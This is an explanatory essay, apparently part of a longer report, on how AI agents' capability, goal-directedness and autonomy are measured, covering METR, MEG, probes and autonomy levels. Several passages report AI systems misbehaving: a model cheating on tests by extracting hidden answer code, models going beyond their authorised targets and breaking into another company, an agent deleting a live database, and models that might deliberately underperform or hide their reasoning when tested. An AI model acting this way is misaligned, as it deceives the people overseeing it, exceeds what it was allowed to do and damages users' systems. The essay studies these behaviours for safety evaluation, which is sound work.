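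Agent benchmarks under-represent much of the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Only 1.4% of the examples concerned management and 0.3% concerned law, although most of the work in both fields is digital. A high average score on these benchmarks is therefore good evidence that an agent can program, but much weaker evidence that it can run an organisation or pose a danger that would require running one.

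### Why a score is usually a lower bound

A model that finds a flaw in a program evidently has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too. The prompt may have been confusing, a tool may have been missing, or the model may have run out of time or refused. Assessors therefore try to get a model to do its best, which they call elicitation. METR first tries several kinds of scaffolding on a small set of practice tasks, then tests the model on a separate, larger set and checks whether the limit on how much text it could use was high enough. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, presumably so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

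Even careful elicitation leaves some doubt about what a model can do. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of the difference was noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old scaffolding. Someone who later finds better scaffolding, or pays for more attempts, may get more out of a model than its assessors did. A group of agents working together may too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

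Cheating, by contrast, can raise a score. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. A stolen answer is fairly good evidence that a model is skilled at breaking into systems, but not that it can do the task, so counting it as a success would inflate the time horizon.

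A model that suspects it is being tested can also distort the result, for example by failing on purpose if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped to establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and a model that can hide its ability might also learn to hide its reasons.

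### Whether the system would use the ability

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0% of cases, despite scoring four points higher on Epoch's capability index. Someone relying on capability scores would have had no reason to predict this improvement, and might have expected the behaviour to get worse.

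Capability and propensity need different kinds of test. Capability is the best that a system can do, so assessors can coach the model and try again, and a single genuine success is informative. Propensity is how often the system does something unprompted. Telling a model to leave its test environment therefore tests its capability to do so, but not its propensity. To measure propensity, assessors have to imitate ordinary use and count how often the behaviour occurs, which is difficult when it is rare. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents a day across a million daily tasks.

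Test conditions also matter more here. OpenAI's production scaffolding changed its models' behaviour substantially, so a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

A model can appear well behaved only because it is too weak to misbehave. A model that cannot leave its test environment will get a perfect score for staying inside, but a more capable version may score much worse. For the same reason, researchers measuring goal-directedness have to control for capability, or they will mistake a lack of skill for a lack of goal-directedness.

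### Why a long time horizon is not autonomy

People often misread a 12-hour time horizon as meaning that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, partly because the horizon is given in hours and partly because of some of the vocabulary. METR has described its method as a way of measuring "autonomous capabilities", and the agents it tests do work without help. Wang and colleagues define autonomy as how well an agent performs as tasks become more complex, while Lassiter and Bent define it as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance. Both definitions describe what an agent could do unaided, which is a form of capability.

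METR explicitly rejects this reading, because the hours measure how difficult the task is for people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon, because an agent that spends a week solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems has still only done one-hour tasks.

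Neither figure shows how closely the agent will be supervised, because whoever deploys it decides that. A manager who gives 12-hour tasks to an agent with a 12-hour horizon should expect it to fail about half of them, even if they are as tidy as METR's, yet a long horizon makes it tempting to supervise less.

A model with a short time horizon isn't necessarily closely supervised either. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about two hours. But deleting the database took only a moment and required only permission to change live data.

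## How can agency be measured?

Measuring agency requires evidence that a goal explains the behaviour. Seeing that a task gets done is not enough, because an assessor can't see the goal itself. A river reaches the sea without trying to, whereas a commuter reaches the office because she means to, but a record of where each journey started and ended would not show which one had a goal.

Most attempts to measure agency build on Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which means working out the behaviour from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. As with AlphaGo, assuming a goal can be a much quicker way to predict behaviour, and in Dennett's view this usefulness justifies attributing the goal. Agency can then be measured, at least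 in principle, by calculating how much assuming a goal improves the predictions.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices*, the source of the earlier thermostat and AlphaGo examples, turns the two stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's moves and compares two explanations. A device follows fixed reactions, such as turning right whenever it faces a wall. An agent has a goal and usually, though not always, takes the best available step towards it. The observer starts by considering the two equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

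P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The observer considered four possible goals, one for each balloon, and more than 100 trillion possible sets of reactions.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
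| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have done | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few sets of fixed reactions would have got there. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation fitted this path better than the device explanation only when the observer allowed that an agent might change its goal.

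The odds therefore depend on which goals and reactions the observer thought of beforehand. The paper acknowledges this and calls its definition of agency relative.

### Would the system adapt if the world changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to argue that observing what a system does is not enough to identify an agent, since an accidental effect can look intended.

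The main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. A quarter of the time, it slips and goes the opposite way from the one it chose. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches sides, the cheese was a reason for its choice. If it keeps going right, it was probably just following a habit.

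By this test, the thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error, since these stop adapting when training ends. A language model is easier to test because a tester can tell it that the world has changed and see what it does.

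*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopted a version of this definition, but the definition gives only a yes or a no, which is little help in comparing two models that would both get a yes. The answer can also depend on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the procedure finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

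### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues used Dennett's idea to measure how goal-directed a system is, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They consider a system goal-directed to the extent that its actions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal. They represent the goal by a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number. In the mouse example without the ice, U is +1 if the mouse reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

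To avoid assuming that only perfect performers have goals, they consider every level of success that a system pursuing the goal might reach. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal itself. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single decision, this gives the following prediction:

P_β(action) = e^(β × U(action)) / (the sum of e^(β × U) over all the actions)

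The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how far the best of these predictions beats a random guess among n actions:

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log P_β(action taken) − log(1/n)]

For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms. The logarithms are natural, and the average is over what the system actually does.

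Suppose the mouse sees the cheese on one side and moves towards it with probability 0.8. A coin toss would give each move a probability of 1/2, and log(1/2) is −0.69. The next table lists several values of β, each expressed as the probability it gives to a move towards the cheese.

| Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Average log probability of the real moves | Gain over a coin toss |
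|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 99% | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best prediction is 80%, which corresponds to β = log 2. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is log 1 = 0 and its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

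Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so a series of ten choices like the mouse's could score up to 6.9. Any comparison of scores from different tasks has to allow for this difference in maximums.

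MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to nearly zero. For agents that played perfectly, enlarging the target from one square to three lowered the score from 37.8 to 16.8, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing the goal.

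Applying this to a modern language model would be much harder. The calculation may be intractable for large problems, and assessors have to be able to run many different behaviours in the same environment. They also have to choose suitable outcomes, because any system that acts consistently looks perfectly directed towards producing its own actions. Measuring how far a language model pursues the goal of writing the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.

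### Why MEG mixes skill with motivation

Two mice can both reach the cheese 80% of the time for different reasons. An eager mouse with a poor nose always goes where it thinks the cheese is, but it is wrong one time in five. A lazy mouse with a perfect nose heads for the cheese 60% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, which is right half the time. Both get a MEG of 0.19, even though a measure of agency should detect that the eager mouse pursues the cheese more consistently.

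If an assessor knew what the eager mouse smelled on each occasion, she could predict its moves from the smell instead of from the cheese's true position, and the mouse would then score 0.69. But assessors usually don't know what a language model noticed or misunderstood. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that measures of this kind largely reflect task performance, which is better evidence of capability than of motivation. The difference matters for judging risk because a weak system that tries hard may become dangerous when its skills improve.

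### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

Goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of its abilities − random return)

The return is the score on the task. A result of 0 means the model does no better than it would by acting at random, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. A result above 1 would indicate that the assessors had underestimated those abilities.

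Suppose two agents book flights, and each agent's return is the average amount it saves a customer. Choosing flights at random saves £20.

| Agent | Actual saving | Saving at full use of its abilities | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £80 | £120 | (80 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 0.6 |
| B | £60 | £60 | (60 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 1.0 |

Agent A is the better travel agent, but B is more goal-directed because it does everything it can. Perhaps A can check nearby airports but often doesn't.

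The difficult part is working out what a model could have achieved. Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts, test the model on each part separately, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in isolation. They used four tasks with simulated blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, after measuring them | Estimating a block's height |
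| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then stack the blocks despite disruptions | The same, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without being told the heights | All of the above |

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The models knew that they could measure a block repeatedly to get a more accurate estimate. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is typically off by only 0.2 cm. To find what a model could achieve on the information-gathering task, the researchers recorded its errors when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then ran 10,000 simulations, in which they added errors of this size to the true heights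 and chose the two blocks that looked tallest. In the tasks that involved stacking two towers, 20% of the model's actions changed at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times each with three, four and five blocks.

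Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still appeared to fall slightly short when measuring the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and proceeded without taking them. The amount of text the model had to keep track of did not explain the decline.

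The models ranked in much the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on a separate test in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly stable property of a model. It was clearly different from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement when this was its whole task, but did no better than other models when it had to plan the arrangement first, so it got a low score for goal-directedness. No model performed the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores because they did about as well as they could.

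Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

These results establish the ratio more convincingly than its cause. A model that measures each block only once may be very effectively pursuing a competing goal, because its developer may have trained it to give short answers and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. The denominator is also uncertain. If a model is equally careless when tested on parts of the task, the assessors will underestimate its abilities and score its goal-directedness too high. If it lacks the skill to combine the parts, the score will be too low. The models' written reasoning showed that they almost always understood how to approach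 the tasks, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment on their successors. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do, but had to leave them out because these models often made up the environment's replies. The finding that models make a half-hearted effort may no longer hold. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were persistent, and many of them ran for days and looked for ways around impossible tasks.

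Researchers have since tried other signs of agency. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate their own motivation before and after a task, as psychologists ask people, so that the ratings can be compared with the models' performance and effort. Ratings are easy to collect, but a model may just repeat what people usually write about such tasks. Lassiter and Bent describe the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It assigns a system a level for each of several qualities, including purpose. At level 0 for purpose, the system only reacts. At level 1 it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at level 4 it sustains goals of its own in different contexts. Such levels would be easy to write into a rule, but they probably still mix skill with motivation, since a system may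 drop a goal because it forgets it rather than because it lacks motivation.

### Measures that look inside the model

The eager mouse and the lazy mouse would be easy to tell apart if one could read their minds. Researchers can do something slightly similar with a neural network by training a small program, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from the network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes while working on an input.

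Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a far-sighted system can do well even when rewards are rare. They measure goal-directedness as the ratio of a behaviour's likelihood under two ways of producing it, such as optimising a randomly chosen reward and acting at random. If the two ways are equally common and a classifier (a program that sorts examples into groups) gives a 75% chance that the behaviour came from optimising a reward, its goal-directedness is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. In small artificial worlds, one of the best clues was whether the system tended to stay where it was, because behaviour that pursued a reward usually kept more options open.

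They then trained copies of a language model, Llama-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten tokens. A classifier that had learned to distinguish the copies by their activations also ordered them correctly after training on a different set of problems. This shows that the kind of feedback a model received can be detected in its activations. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that gets feedback on one token in an answer needn't be planning further ahead than one that gets feedback on all of them.

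*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to separating a model's goals from its beliefs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way through grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid visible. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

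The model was easier to distract with a key. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associated keys with progress in games. Someone measuring only behaviour might easily mistake this for a goal of collecting keys.

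Arghal and colleagues next trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The map identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly and placed the model and its destination near their true positions, but was vague about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to this map. In such cases the model may have been pursuing its goal well with poor information, like the mouse with the bad nose.

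The 58% should be read with some caution. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also agreed slightly better with the real grid (about 87%) than with the reconstructed one (82.5%), which suggests the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid. The researchers think this happened partly because they reduced each blurry position to a single square, and the fit improved when they allowed several.

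The activations also contained traces of a plan. After the model had reasoned, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. The same kind of probe, using activations from before the reasoning, predicted all of the model's next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Reading information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the activations in a single layer, the model's choices didn't change as expected if the information there controlled its behaviour. Only altering all the layers at once had an effect. The evidence for an internal map is good, but the evidence that this map controls the model's behaviour is incomplete.

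*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring three properties from a model's activations and adjusting them with "agency sliders". Preference rigidity is how consistently the model keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance, and goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail. A probe would estimate each property, and software would add a correction to the activations until the estimate reached the chosen setting. The paper also suggests that regulators could use the estimates to set legal caps on agency.

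Boddy and Joseph have not yet reported any experiments, so nobody knows whether the sliders would work. They propose linear probes, the simplest kind, which reached only 39% accuracy on the grid map, compared with 76% for a more flexible probe, though goal persistence might be easier to read than a map. Independent operation is a form of autonomy in the sense used here, so combining it with goal persistence and preference rigidity would merge agency and autonomy again. Preference rigidity also isn't always dangerous, because it can make a model keep refusing to help make a weapon, however often somebody asks.

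Researchers can check a slider's reading of goal persistence against an agent's behaviour. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) studies goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. If turning down the slider didn't make an agent give up or change course more readily, the probe would be measuring something other than goal persistence.

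### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better instruments will help, arguing in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of the system. Most of their examples are variations on the mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any, and an observer can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. In another, a stone that craves cheese replaces the mouse. It can't move, so staying still is the best it can do. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

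MacDermott and colleagues have a fairly good answer to these cases. Their score is zero whenever the system can't affect the outcome, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. A hungry mouse in an empty grid, for example, gives an observer no evidence of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone case, and they consider such problems technical and easy to address. They also think the capability-based approach of Everitt and colleagues could help, since it compares what the stone does only with what a stone can do.

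Their objection about the description of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each description fits what it did. MacDermott and colleagues found a version of this problem in their cliff experiment. When the target covered several squares, the agents always headed for the nearest ones, so a narrower goal than the real one explained their behaviour better. More experiments can rule out some descriptions. One could offer the mouse a different cheese, or move the cheese to another grid, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

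Adding a second mouse creates a different problem. If two mice compete for the cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, the right response depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits MEG in its present form, because real systems do influence one another, as the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face showed. Simply comparing what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved might still work, though someone would have to decide how much of a group's result to credit to each member.

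Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train a probe to identify which task a network had learned from its weights (its fixed internal settings). The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that many different settings can produce the same goal, so no single internal feature identifies it. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that looks only for something yellow is in fact searching for cheese.

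The experiment proves less than this. Networks can do the same job with their parts arranged in a different order, so comparing raw weights across separately trained networks is an especially hard test. Xu and Rivera looked at activations instead, as did Arghal and colleagues, and their probes did find information. But a map that marks the destination shows only that the model represents where the destination is, not that the model is trying to get there.

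The best general reply is that a measurement can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and we can measure either once we say which we mean. Similarly, two assessors who agree on the goal, the outcomes that count and the setting should get the same number when they apply MEG to the same behaviour. *Agents and Devices* took an observer-relative view from the start, as Dennett's approach suggests one should. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say they are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

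A regulator can use a relative measure of agency, as long as she doesn't treat a score for stacking blocks as a fixed amount of agency inside the model. She would need scores for the goals and settings that matter to her, and would need to check that those scores predict what the model does elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues think this would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put agents in realistic simulations with other agents and observe how persistently they behave, without attributing goals to them. This avoids arguments about what an agent really wants, and it would also work for groups. However, the simulation has to resemble how people will later use the agents, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that these uses keep changing.

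Simulations do have an advantage when nobody knows which goal to look for. Everitt and colleagues' ratio covers only the goal in the prompt. When OpenAI set its agents cybersecurity tasks, for example, a test of how hard they worked at those tasks would not, by itself, have shown that many would break into another company to find out how the scoring worked. With MEG, an assessor can search a whole family of goals. This would be useful if the assessor suspected, say, that a recommendation system was trying to change its users' tastes in some unknown way, but only if those tastes were included among the outcomes.

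## How is autonomy measured?

Assessors can measure autonomy without inferring hidden goals, because they can often see whether a person is involved, but deciding which kind of involvement to count is difficult. For example, a hospital may let a newly qualified surgeon operate alone even though she still needs a colleague's advice on hard cases, and that colleague may or may not be present on a given day.

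An AI agent's autonomy can mean three things. Permitted autonomy is how far the agent's settings and rules let it act without a person. Needed autonomy is the most it can have while still getting the help it needs to do the job well. Exercised autonomy is how far it acts without people in practice. These can differ for a single agent, and each measurement method captures some of them better than others.

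### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. To illustrate this, they keep the model, tools and environment fixed and change only the user's role. Their agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level of autonomy, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

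| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code while the user does the research | The plan and every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Can edit the plan and take over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, but asks which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
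| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login page, needs a key for an analysis tool or wants a decision confirmed | Can approve, refuse, supply passwords and choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Finds the data, runs the analysis and polishes the report without asking anything | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Neighbouring levels differ mainly in what the agent asks the user. When writing a report, for example, a Level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, whereas a Level 4 agent chooses bullet points and asks only for approval. A Level 5 agent works around any obstacle on its own. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound over many steps. They think it is easier to justify in closed test environments and for work so complex that a user's intervention would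 make the result worse.

The five configurations show that developers have a choice, but not that an agent will keep to the level they chose. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, had a language model run companies in a simulated beer supply chain, with written instructions for each of the five levels. The Level 1 instructions, for example, forbade the model to carry out its own suggestions without the user's approval. The researchers then calculated a score from what the model did:

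Autonomy score = w₁ × (tasks the agent created / all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks on which it consulted the user / all tasks)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, so the score can range from 0 to 1. Across 240 runs, scores fell between 0.33 and 0.97, but most were high and the average was 0.83. Written instructions alone therefore seem to be a weak way to lower autonomy. A setting that blocks an action until the user approves it would be harder for a model to ignore.

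Part of the clustering may come from the formula, because an agent can raise its score by dividing its work into smaller pieces. Each agent started with three goals. If an agent adds three tasks of its own and consults the user on one, its score with equal weights is 0.67. If it adds 27 tasks and consults the user on one, its score is 0.93, although the user has been just as involved.

Higher autonomy scores were associated with lower costs for the simulated distributor but higher costs for the retailer. More autonomy did not always improve performance, which fits the view that autonomy is distinct from ability.

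### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues also propose a test they call an assisted evaluation. The assessor picks a set of tasks and a success rate, T, that the agent must reach. She first runs the agent with nobody helping it. If it reaches T, she classes it as Level 5.

If the agent doesn't reach T, the assessor repeats the tasks with a standby user who can approve or refuse its actions, as at Level 4. If the agent still falls short, the user also gives advice in the next round, as at Level 3, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches T. The standby user, who can be a person or another AI, records the help given. The assessor then assigns a level by comparing this record with the descriptions of the five levels. A Level 1 agent would need all five rounds, so to save money the assessor can start at the level she expects and move up or down.

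The choice of T affects the answer. Suppose an agent gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (Level 5) | 55% |
| Approvals (Level 4) | 60% |
| Advice as well (Level 3) | 82% |
| Shared work (Level 2) | 93% |
| Full direction by the user (Level 1) | 97% |

This agent is Level 5 with T at 50%, Level 3 at 80%, and Level 2 at 90%. Someone who sees only the level can't tell how often the agent fails.

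The test also mixes design with ability. One agent may fail without help because its developers made it wait for answers, and another because it can't do the statistics. Both get a low level, even if the second agent's developers let it run all night. The result is therefore good evidence of how much help an agent needs, but poor evidence of how much autonomy its developers permitted. Wang and colleagues, whose definition of autonomy amounts to capability, allow no help and instead raise the complexity of the tasks until the agent's success rate falls below a set threshold.

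Another approach is to count how often people step in. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a measure called TCR@k, the task completion rate when a person may intervene at most k times. TCR@0 is the rate with no help, and TCR with unlimited interventions measures only whether the agent can solve the task. Assessors can plot the rate against k instead of choosing a threshold. The paper applies the measure to agents that need approval only when an action would break a rule about where information may go. These agents can reduce the number of approvals they need by choosing plans that would break fewer rules. Counting interventions this way gives a one-word approval the same weight as an hour of advice.

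### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, could issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the developer later added a tool for editing databases, for example, the agent would need a new certificate, because it would face new situations in which it ought to ask before acting.

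Certificates could help correct safety rules based only on whether an agent can do something dangerous by itself. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails to earn money alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve". It is about as risky as an agent that needs no click. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only Level 5 agents might hardly communicate and would be hard to steer.

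The assisted test is not well suited to issuing these certificates. It measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, whereas a certificate is meant to guarantee that the agent won't exceed its certified level of autonomy. To check this, an issuer would have to give the agent tasks it could finish only by skipping a required approval, and see whether it did. OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permissions on impossible tasks is closer to such a check.

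Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a similar document for banks. It covers one deployed agent and states how autonomously the agent works, where it works, what actions it can take and under which controls. A bank can start with its own description of the agent, then add results from its own tests and later from those of an independent assessor. A new model version or wider access for the agent can invalidate the document.

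### Reading the code

Running an unfamiliar agent to measure its autonomy can be expensive and risky, so in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read the agent's code instead. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for making agents, on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, make up what they call impact, and the other three make up oversight.

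| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications scored low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host computer | 1, 2, 7 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Agents interact without limit | 2, 5, 3 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 |
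| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Impact consists mostly of affordances. An agent that can run any code but asks before every step would score high on impact, although it has little autonomy in the narrower sense. Cihon and colleagues report the attributes separately, so a reader can still see the difference.

Many of the scores depend on a single setting. AutoGen's setting for human input determines whether an agent consults the user after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Most developers kept the framework's default settings for oversight, so the people who write such frameworks may influence the autonomy of many agents.

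Three researchers scored each application. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67). It was lowest for actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to trace.

Even a clear setting in an agent's code can be misleading. An agent set to "always" consult its user may still continue after a delay if its developers programmed an automatic reply. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while others work without asking anyone. Inspecting code takes little effort and shows what developers permitted, but not how users respond.

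Because outsiders usually can't read a commercial product's code, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) used public documents and demonstrations to apply the five levels to 30 agents. Chat assistants generally operated at Levels 1 to 3 and agents that control a web browser at Levels 4 and 5. Platforms for building business agents were at Level 1 or 2 while someone designed an agent, but the finished agent often ran at Levels 3 to 5, started by an event such as a new email. ChatGPT ranged from Level 1 when answering a question to Level 4 when acting on websites, so it makes more sense to give a level to a particular use than to a product. Four of the 30 agents had no documented way to stop them, although even Level 5 requires an off switch.

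### What usage records show

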